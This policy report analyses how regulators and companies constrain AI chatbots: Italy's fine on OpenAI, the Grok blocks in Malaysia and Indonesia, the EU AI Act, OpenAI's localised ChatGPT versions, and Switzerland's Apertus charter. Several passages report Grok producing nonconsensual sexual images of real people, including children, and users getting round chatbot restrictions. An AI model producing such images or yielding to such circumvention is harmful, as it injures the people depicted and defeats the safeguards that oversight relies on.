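The Garante's investigation continued after ChatGPT came back, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the main finding, that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it and had never run the publicity campaign, one of the two demands that OpenAI did not have to meet before ChatGPT could return. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign.

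OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company guaranteed the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) depended on which country's authority was entitled to decide. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante had opened penalty proceedings.

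The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge, Damiana Colla, found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. She added that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the infringements in order to determine which authority had jurisdiction over them.

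The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, describes it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. But the reasons the court published later depend almost entirely on one procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out. Colla did not rule on OpenAI's other nine objections, so the court never decided whether the company had a legal basis for its training.

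The judgment lets a company change which regulator can punish it, even during a case, by establishing itself in another EU country. But Colla noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still allows any national authority concerned to take urgent provisional measures for up to three months. The Garante could therefore order another block lasting as long as the one in 2023, but would normally have to leave any fine to Ireland.

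### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexually explicit images of real people, including women and children, without their consent. Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, where users also spread the images. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report bad images. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the regulator concluded that this did not address risks from the tool's design, and it restricted access on 11 January. It cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which prohibits obscene content online.

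Indonesia had already blocked Grok. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes the two countries as the first to do so. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* reports that the Indonesian communications ministry used a 2020 regulation on private operators of electronic systems. The minister, Meutya Hafid, said the block would protect women and children from sexual exploitation, and asked X for an explanation.

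After criticism from several governments, X said on 15 January that it had taken technical measures to stop users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit images of real people in revealing clothing. It said it would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such content is illegal. xAI was introducing similar restrictions in the separate Grok app.

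Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. The regulator cited "initial assurances" and promised to keep monitoring the service, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X told the regulator the required measures were in place, but Channels TV noted that the regulator did not specify those measures.

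Indonesia followed on 1 February, after blocking Grok for about three weeks. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that the ministry allowed access "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision". In a letter to the minister, X had promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and an incident-response procedure. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official saying the ministry would verify these measures continuously and block Grok again if it found violations. Neither government reported a test showing that Grok had stopped producing the images.

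### Leverage and its limits

| | Italy, ChatGPT | Malaysia, Grok | Indonesia, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Privacy law | Law on online content | Rules for electronic system operators |
| Who cut access | OpenAI | The regulator | The ministry |
| Length | 29 days | 12 days | About three weeks |
| Basis for return | Seven published demands | Assurances at a meeting | A written commitment |
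| Threat afterwards | Further urgent measures and fines | Monitoring | Another block |

None of these regulators needed the developer's agreement to act, and each could set conditions for the company's return. The Garante had the strongest position because it could threaten penalties, and other authorities could have copied its order under the same EU-wide privacy law. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT while OpenAI and the Garante were negotiating. The Garante had also published its demands, so anyone could compare them with what OpenAI did.

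The effect of the Grok blocks is harder to judge. X announced its main changes four days after Malaysia's block, but other governments were also condemning the images, some had opened inquiries, and Malaysia had appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings. The two blocks probably added to the pressure, though X may have made the changes without them.

The Malaysian and Indonesian blocks were also easy to avoid. They worked through the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find a website's address. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that people got around them with virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country and are often free or cheap. An automated reply from Grok's account on X described the Malaysian block as "pretty lightweight". Even a perfect block could not have removed images already shared,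 or stopped someone abroad from making new ones of a Malaysian woman.

The Italian order had a similar limit. It could stop OpenAI from serving people in Italy, but the company had already trained its models, and none of the nine demands required it to retrain them.

The people affected had little part in any of the settlements. The MCMC had received 17 complaints about Grok by 22 January, and the minister mentioned them in parliament, but only officials and X attended the meeting that preceded Grok's return. In Italy the Garante started its investigation on its own initiative, but it won individual rights that people could later use without its help.

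### A disputed system under the AI Act

The AI Act addresses the possibility that a system restricted in one EU country may be lawful in the next, a problem that neither Malaysia nor Indonesia faced. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would fall outside it.

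In a hypothetical case, a Finnish company sells a program that scores applicants for housing assistance. Towns in Finland and Portugal start using it in December 2027. The Portuguese market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the Act, receives evidence that the program ranks disabled applicants below others with the same need.

Under Article 79 the authority evaluates the program and works with the national body that protects the rights at stake, in this case probably an equality body. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the program within a set period of no more than 15 working days. Except in an emergency, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing the order. The company has to apply any correction throughout the EU.

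If the company does not do enough, Portugal can ban or restrict the program on its own territory. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody does, the Portuguese measure counts as justified under the Act. If Finland objects, or the Commission itself thinks the measure breaches EU law, the dispute goes to the Commission under Article 81. The Commission consults the authority and the company and must decide within six months of the original notification.

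| Step | Date in the example | Date if the Act bans the practice outright |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal orders a correction | 10 January 2028 | 10 January 2028 |
| Last day for the company to comply | 31 January | 31 January |
| Portugal bans the program and notifies the others | 1 February | 1 February |
| Last day for objections | 1 May | 2 March |
| Last day for the Commission's decision | 1 August | 1 April |

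If the Commission sides with Portugal, every member state must take appropriate measures against the program, such as withdrawing it from the market. If it sides with Finland, Portugal must lift its ban. Finland's objection only obliges the Commission to decide, so it is not a veto. Portugal can veto the program within its own borders, but only until the Commission overrules it. The Act does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline.

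The ban in Portugal stays in force during the dispute, but the Finnish towns can keep using the program unless their own authority intervenes. A disabled applicant in Finland could therefore be scored by the program until August. A shorter deadline would help that applicant but would give the Commission less time to examine the evidence.

If the program meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people's rights, Article 82 allows the Portuguese authority, after consulting the rights body, to order the company to remove the risk. The Commission reviews this order too, but with no fixed deadline. The Act's requirements are general, and an authority confined to them would have to tolerate harms that the drafters had not foreseen, though developers may reasonably complain that they cannot know in advance what more an authority will demand.

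### When a company says its system is not high-risk

The developer classifies its own system first. Under Article 6, a system in a listed field, such as benefits or asylum, is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. The developer must record its reasoning. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate them.

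The Finnish company might argue that its program only sorts files for a housing officer. The Portuguese authority could answer that scoring applicants from their personal details is profiling. Under Article 80, the authority's view prevails at this stage, and it can order the company to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline it sets. If the company does not comply, the procedure for bans, objections and a Commission decision applies. The company can challenge the order in a national court. If it deliberately misclassified the program to avoid the rules, it also faces a fine.

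Under this arrangement, authorities do not have to check every minor tool before a public body can use it. Its weakness is that an authority needs sufficient reason to open an evaluation, and a wrongly exempted system has less of the paperwork that might provide that reason. A claimant who has lost housing assistance may notice a problem before any official does.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

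The Act treats general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the systems that companies build on them. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on these models. The same rules apply to a model funded by a member state, once its developer puts it on the EU market. The AI Office can also supervise a system that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

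Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for the decision to be reconsidered after six months.

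In a dispute, the Commission can first request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Such commitments would bind the company more firmly than the assurances X gave Malaysia.

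The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties, withholding information, denying access or ignoring a required measure. It must first give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply.

A developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but on complicated technical questions they usually check only whether the Commission made an obvious error. The Commission must state its reasons, which still gives a developer more to base a challenge on than Anthropic had in June 2026, when the US government suspended Fable 5 without publishing its order or its reasons.

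Outsiders have few ways to start such a case. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and a company that has built a system on someone else's model can complain about that model's developer. The chapter on general-purpose models gives members of the public no similar right to complain.

### What affected people can do

The Act gives affected people and the bodies that represent them four main forms of protection. None is a veto.

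The first is an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which Article 27 requires a public body to make before it starts using most kinds of high-risk system. The housing department would have to describe how it will use the program, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the program and what will happen if something goes wrong. The department would then send the results to the market surveillance authority and put a summary in an EU database, which is public for most uses but not for policing, asylum or border control. The Act does not require the department to consult housing applicants, or to abandon the program if the results are bad. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, this procedure would rank no higher than informing people.

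Article 77 lets equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system, if they need them for their work. If the documents do not show whether the system has broken the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body could obtain evidence this way that an individual applicant would have little chance of getting, but the Act does not allow it to switch the system off.

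Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person whose privacy complaint goes unanswered for three months can take the data protection authority to court.

Article 86 gives an individual the right to an explanation. An applicant refused housing assistance on the basis of the program's score could ask the department what part the program played and what the main elements of the decision were. The refusal stands while she asks, and the department does not have to reconsider it afterwards. The explanation may still help her appeal, because an unexplained score is difficult to challenge. Public bodies must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make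 or assist decisions about them; otherwise, few applicants would know to ask for an explanation.

People who want to stop a system altogether therefore have to persuade an authority to act or go to court under other laws. Opponents of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, successfully challenged it in court under such laws.

### What applies now and what has been postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties days before they were due to start.

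| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models, the procedure in Articles 79 to 82, and complaints | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
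| High-risk duties in listed fields such as benefits, asylum and policing, including the impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover the kind of images that led Malaysia and Indonesia to block Grok. The postponement affects the housing program more than the table suggests. The rights to documents and explanations are in a part of the Act that already applies, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. An applicant probably cannot use these rights before then. If a public authority is already using a high-risk system when the duties begin, that system has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly.

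The delay gives companies and public bodies time to prepare, and standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that developers need. But people already subject to automated decisions must rely on privacy, equality and administrative law for longer.

No authority has yet been able to use Articles 79 to 82 to enforce the high-risk requirements. The Commission has had the power to restrict general-purpose models and fine their developers only since August 2026, and it is not publicly known to have done either. Italy's Garante issued its 2023 order under an older law, and it could act within days because the duties it was enforcing were already in force.

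## ChatGPT for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates: adapting a foreign model

A government can ask the developer of a foreign chatbot for a version adapted to the country instead of blocking it. On 6 February 2026 OpenAI published rules for such versions and said it was testing one with students in Estonia. The same day the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was preparing another for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Governments can change the language, tone and some of the content of these versions, but OpenAI keeps the underlying model and decides which changes to allow.

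### What the government gets and what OpenAI keeps

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad and offer citizens a customised ChatGPT, in coordination with the US government. The company aimed to begin with ten countries or regions. OpenAI argues that few countries can train a leading model themselves, so most will do better to adapt one.

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI adapts an existing model through post-training. Training a new model for each country would cost too much. To improve the model's use of a local dialect, for example, OpenAI can make better use of samples already in the training data.

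Some changes need only written instructions, which the model receives with each conversation. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a maths tutor instructed to offer hints but never the full solution. If a student tells it to ignore those instructions, it should keep giving hints. A school system could apply its own teaching methods in this way without training the model further.

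Neither government receives the model's weights, and OpenAI can replace the model that each country's service runs on. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that on 29 January 2026 the company gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4.1 and several other models. Customers who had built their own services on those models could keep using them, and a government might negotiate a longer notice period.

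### The Model Spec's order of authority

The Model Spec ranks instructions so that the model can resolve conflicts between them. The table follows the version of 27 October 2025, which has five levels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI calls the third level "developer", meaning a customer that builds a service on its models. The table uses "customer" instead, because OpenAI is itself the developer in the usual sense.

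| Level | Who sets the rule | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody during a conversation | No hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI | Follow local law |
| Customer | The customer, or a default in the Spec | The customer or OpenAI | No definitive legal or medical advice |
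| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | The user, the customer or OpenAI | Objectivity and honesty |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Any of them, even by implication | Willingness to discuss any topic |

Until September 2025, the top two levels had equal authority. OpenAI then separated them, so a message it writes for one country's version cannot override a root rule. OpenAI would have to change the rule itself, and the change would apply everywhere.

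A local restriction has more force if OpenAI writes it than if the government does. A restriction in one of OpenAI's system messages outranks anything a ministry or its staff type. The ministry's own instructions outrank those of its staff.

OpenAI gives customers wide latitude because it expects that customers who restrict their users too much will lose those users to competitors. That reasoning works for a shopping assistant but less well for a public body, because a civil servant usually cannot choose which chatbot the ministry provides.

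### The localisation rules of 6 February 2026

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists "red lines" that apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. The last red line is a commitment to protect people's privacy when they use AI.

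OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. People should have easy access to trustworthy safety information. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also tell the user about anything it adds.

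The February post is stricter on balance than the Spec it summarises. The Spec says localisation must not override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance", and the post omits that exception. The Spec's promise also does not protect guidelines, including the guideline that the model should not avoid a topic merely because it is controversial. A local version of ChatGPT might therefore avoid politics more often without breaking the promise. OpenAI could answer that avoiding controversial topics breaches another part of the Spec, which forbids the model to steer users towards its own agenda.

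OpenAI encourages customers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the additional promises but does not require them to, subject to its usage policies. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for educational institutions, so Estonian students probably have only this weaker assurance, even though OpenAI announced the pilot in the same post as its consumer promises.

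### The Estonian pilot and the Emirati version

In Estonia, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT that incorporated the local curriculum and approach to teaching. The February post does not give the number of students, report any results, or identify who in Estonia approves the changes.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) also sets separate rules for users aged 13 to 17. Among other things, the model should refuse to help a teenager hide dangerous behaviour and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI describes these as safeguards on top of its hard rules, so an Estonian school probably could not switch them off.

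OpenAI has confirmed less about the Emirati project. Its officials told Semafor that the company was designing a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. Semafor's unnamed sources said that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and that the new version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

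That last claim rests on a single source and describes what one side wanted, so it does not show that OpenAI agreed. Albergotti also reported that details were still under discussion and that the finished version "may come with content restrictions". OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, changing it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

The harm done by a political line would also depend on its purpose. If the chatbot helps officials draft letters, it may reasonably use the government's terms and describe its policies as the government would. The same instructions would be more troubling in a service for the public, where people might take the answers as neutral. The Spec lets a customer choose a political viewpoint. Its root rules forbid content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group, but allow persuasion aimed at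 a general audience.

G42 has unusual influence for a customer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Altman was seeking another $50 billion when Semafor published its report. If OpenAI refused a request from the UAE government, it could lose investment as well as a contract, though none of this shows that it relaxed a rule for the UAE.

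### What Abu Dhabi has received since

In November 2026 Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, signed several agreements with OpenAI. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), one project translates government rules into a form that AI systems can apply. The software helps officials check permit and certificate applications and links each assessment to the rule behind it. Officials make the final decision. OpenAI's models run on servers in the UAE.

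The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that this project so far consists of a single pilot, on food imports. OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, part of G42, to spread its technology through government, business and education. Neither report describes the chatbot that Semafor wrote about, so they do not show whether OpenAI finished it or what political line it takes.

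Inception42 has also launched a product closer to that description. Zawya's *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*, a company press release, presents Seraj as an Arabic model for governments and businesses. Inception42 developed it with Microsoft by further training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on selected Arabic material about language, culture and specialist subjects, and on examples of how to handle safety problems. The company suggests using it in government, education, Islamic studies and the media. Seraj may have nothing to do with the version that OpenAI officials described to Semafor, but it shows that a local partner can go beyond written instructions and help shape the training, including the safety examples that can influence what the model refuses.

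### One question about gay rights

Suppose a country bans the promotion of homosexuality, and a teacher there asks the ordinary ChatGPT what rights same-sex couples have in other countries and what the arguments are for granting those rights. Albergotti gives a similar example, in which ChatGPT tells the user that the request violates local law.

No root rule forbids answering the question. The system-level rule on local law applies next, and OpenAI must decide what the law prohibits. Describing foreign marriage laws may be legal, while listing arguments in favour of them may count as promotion. If so, ChatGPT should describe the laws, leave out the arguments and tell the teacher what kind of material is missing and why. Refusing the whole question would be hard to justify under the Spec unless the law banned any discussion of the subject, because the model must still avoid undermining people's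 ability to form informed opinions.

The notice tells the teacher that something is missing, but the answer is still one-sided if ChatGPT leaves out the arguments for same-sex marriage and keeps those against it. OpenAI could instead leave out both sets of arguments and describe only the laws, which would be fairer but would censor more than the law requires.

A civil servant writing guidance for schools might ask the same question through a government version. If the answer omits something because of the law, the Spec still requires a notice, and the ministry cannot override this rule. But OpenAI could override it with a system message, and its February promise of a notice covers only consumer products.

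The ministry might also want the chatbot to give only the government's position on family policy, although no law requires this. OpenAI promises not to allow this kind of bias in the ordinary ChatGPT, but in a government version the customer can override the default of objectivity. The Spec gives the example of a customer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The model normally must not apply such instructions in a way that would mislead the user, but the Spec makes an exception for instructions that the customer marks as confidential.

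| What the authorities want | Ordinary ChatGPT | Government version |
|---|---|---|
| To leave out material that the law prohibits | Allowed, with a notice in each answer | Allowed, with a notice unless OpenAI waives it |
| To give only the official position, though no law requires it | Not allowed | Allowed, and the user may not know |
| To insult gay people | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| To identify gay people for punishment | Not allowed | Not allowed |

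The rules thus protect civil servants better against legal censorship than against political bias that their employer introduces. People can read a law that imposes censorship, but a confidential instruction to introduce such bias may leave no public trace.

The comparison also depends on the model following its rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Albergotti notes that users can sometimes get around restrictions. Further training for one country could weaken behaviour that OpenAI meant to keep. OpenAI has released tests that compare its models' answers with the Spec. Publishing the results for each local version would help outsiders check those versions.

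### Who decides whether a change crosses a red line

OpenAI interprets its own red lines. Neither the Spec nor the February post provides for an arbitrator, a joint committee or an appeal. If a ministry considered its restriction ordinary compliance with the law, and OpenAI considered it persecution or "scaled exclusion", they would have to negotiate.

The phrase "scaled exclusion", for example, could mean shutting a group of people out of a service or removing a group's views from the answers that a whole country receives. The law in the example might cross a red line under the second reading, but probably not under the first. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, argues that training models to obey only the instructions that OpenAI considers good for society would make the company a judge of morality at a very broad level. But OpenAI cannot avoid that role altogether,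 because someone has to decide which laws amount to persecution.

Either side could also walk away from the deal. The Emirati government has some physical control over OpenAI's models because they run on servers inside the country, but this does not give it the right to alter them. The US government could stop a project too using the export controls it used against Fable 5.

People who use the local version have no part in this. They can switch to the ordinary ChatGPT if their government permits it, and OpenAI presents its consumer products as always offering users a transparent experience. Albergotti thinks governments will find AI harder to control than social media, partly because open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Such models may help a determined dissident, but a student or civil servant will often use whatever the school or ministry provides.

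### Who inside OpenAI can say no

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a broad group across the company approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, safety, policy, legal and other teams take part. It does not specify whether one member of the group can block a change. OpenAI publishes new versions but does not announce each one in a blog post, so an outsider may have to compare the texts to see what changed. OpenAI's summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to the red lines or to localisation.

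OpenAI can adapt a model for a government without changing the Spec, by using more detailed policies and system messages, which it may keep confidential. Outsiders can therefore learn the general limits from the published Spec, but not what OpenAI agreed with a particular government.

The Safety and Security Committee has a clearer veto over releases. It belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, and its chairman is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation after the company accepted conditions. Under those conditions, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider the company's mission and disregard shareholders'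 financial interests.

These powers are better suited to a model that could help someone build a weapon than to one that repeats a government's view of its critics. Whether political bias counts as a safety issue is debatable, and the committee might never examine it. The two attorneys general could sue OpenAI if it broke its commitments, but they are American state officials. An Estonian parent or an Emirati civil servant could write to them but could not make them act.

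### For and against limits held by a company

An advantage of company-held limits is that one government cannot remove them for its own population. If each state could set every rule, a government that persecuted a minority could order a chatbot to help. OpenAI's published red lines forbid that in every country, and users and journalists can hold the company to them. The protection matters most where courts and elections do little to restrain the government. The UAE's rulers are hereditary, so transferring all control to them would not give the population more say.

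The objection is that nobody in the adopting country authorised OpenAI to set the limits. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) makes this argument about Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Abiri, a law professor, praises the document but distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, because publishing values does not make a company accountable to the people it affects. A team in San Francisco decided how Claude should behave in dozens of countries. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's Model Spec, although OpenAI collects public comments and has changed the text in response.

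Abiri also doubts that voluntary principles will survive once they become inconvenient, and cites OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to introduce personalised advertising after two years of insisting that it was incompatible with trustworthy AI. This somewhat overstates the reversal, since Altman had called advertising "a last resort" rather than ruling it out. Still, OpenAI can rewrite its localisation rules without the consent of any government or user. When it launched OpenAI for Countries, it promised "democratic AI", including safeguards against governments using AI to amass control. A chatbot that promoted a monarchy's politics would be hard to reconcile with that promise, but no outside body could compel OpenAI to refuse to provide one.

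The objection has different consequences in the two countries. Estonia has an elected parliament and public bodies that already decide what schools teach. They could approve the chatbot's local instructions, publish them and answer to voters for the result, while OpenAI kept its red lines. The UAE has no comparable way for the public to authorise a political line. OpenAI's red lines may be the only limits there that the government did not write. That is a reason to keep them, even though OpenAI has no public mandate either.

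## Publicly funded models: who writes the values of a national model

A government that pays for its own language model does not have to accept a foreign company's red lines, but someone still has to decide how the model should behave. In Switzerland, researchers at public universities wrote the values of a model called Apertus and then asked 163 residents whether they agreed. Researchers in Denmark have proposed that citizens and developers together write a document setting out a model's values, include the minority's objections in it, and keep revising it. They cite a 2023 American experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 members of the public had proposed and voted on.

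### The Swiss AI Charter

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes training the model on text in more than 1,800 languages, about 40 per cent of it in languages other than English. The team published the model's weights, its training code and the scripts for rebuilding its data. It also published the model's values in full, so Swiss residents can read them, whereas OpenAI may keep the instructions for a government's version of ChatGPT confidential.

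The Swiss AI Charter sets out these values in eleven articles, which take up a little over two pages. Much of it would suit a chatbot in any country, such as the principles that the model should give accurate answers, refuse dangerous requests and admit that it is an AI. Other clauses draw on Swiss political tradition. Under Article 7, the model should favour consensus over "winner-take-all outcomes", prefer local solutions to central ones, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts".

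That last clause is a political position, though many Swiss people may like it. A resident who wants to abolish the army next year or introduce a basic income at once would be talking to a model designed to favor gradual change. The same article requires the model to present information neutrally and separate facts from advocacy, so its clauses can conflict when someone asks about a sudden reform.

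The project's own team wrote the charter and then surveyed members of the public about it. The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, an online service for finding survey participants, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88 per cent passed an attention check. Each respondent read the charter's articles one at a time, in random order, and rated how far a chatbot should follow each, from "always" to "definitely not".

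The team reports average agreement of 97.3 per cent, excluding neutral answers. With those included, about 91 per cent of answers were favourable. Preventing harm had the strongest support, and the article against giving licensed professional advice had the weakest, at 92.6 per cent by the team's measure. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, they put knowledge and sound reasoning first. Collective decision-making, the article with the most distinctively Swiss content, ranked among the lowest.

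These results are good evidence that few residents object to the charter's general aims, but weaker evidence that residents would have written the same charter. Respondents rated whole articles, so someone who liked seven of the eight clauses in Article 7 and disliked the one on gradual change had no way to say so. They saw no alternative wording and did not have to choose between conflicting principles, although people who share broad values tend to disagree about such choices. A respondent who answered "definitely not" to everything could lower an article's average rating but could not remove the article.

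The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, planned to let other institutions and communities revise the charter. Until it does, the public is only consulted, which is a middle rung on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

### How the charter reached the model

A charter affects a model only through training, and each step of that training involved choices that the survey did not cover. The team first used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate controversial prompts, on which people's answers depend on their ideology, from prompts with a single correct answer. It then added prompts from two other collections to the controversial group, giving 72,698 controversial prompts and about 380,000 others. The team applied the charter only to the controversial prompts and used an existing scoring model, which rewards qualities such as correctness and helpfulness,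 for the rest.

The classifier was only roughly accurate, matching 73 per cent of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of the items, so part of the error reflects disagreement about what counts as controversial.

Several models, including Apertus, then wrote answers to the controversial prompts. The team gave Qwen3-32B the charter and had it score each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the principles. Qwen3-32B then compared the five best answers in pairs, and the team used the scores and rankings to train Apertus towards the answers that did well.

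The final interpreter of the Swiss charter was therefore a Chinese model. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models resemble judges because both must apply general language to situations its authors did not foresee. On that view, the choice of judge matters about as much as the text. Earlier tests found Communist Party framing in most of Qwen's Chinese-language answers to sensitive political prompts. Apertus did not necessarily inherit this framing, since a model may apply a Swiss text fairly even if its own answers on Chinese politics are slanted. To check the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and tested how well the judge's scores reflected the decline. This could not establish whether the judge applied the charter fairly, because a judge can pass that test and still disagree with most Swiss residents about which of two well-written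 answers on immigration is more neutral. Asking a few hundred residents to rank the same pairs of answers would have been a better check.

The charter does not bind anyone who modifies the model. Apertus has a permissive licence that lets anyone with its weights train it further. The team recommends instructions for chatbots that include a summary of the charter, but a ministry or company running its own copy can delete those instructions. The researchers can decide what Apertus is like at release, but they have no veto over how others change it afterwards.

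### Refusals by website owners and publishers

Website owners had more power over Apertus than the people who answered the survey. A site can publish a file, robots.txt, listing the pages that automated programs should not collect. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in force when they collected the page, so a newspaper that began refusing AI crawlers in 2024 would still have its 2019 articles in the training data.

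The Apertus team applied websites' opt-outs from AI crawling retroactively. It fetched the January 2025 version of each available robots.txt file from the million English-language domains and million domains in other languages that contributed most text to two large public collections. If a file blocked AI crawlers from some content, the team deleted that content from all its data going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the multilingual text.

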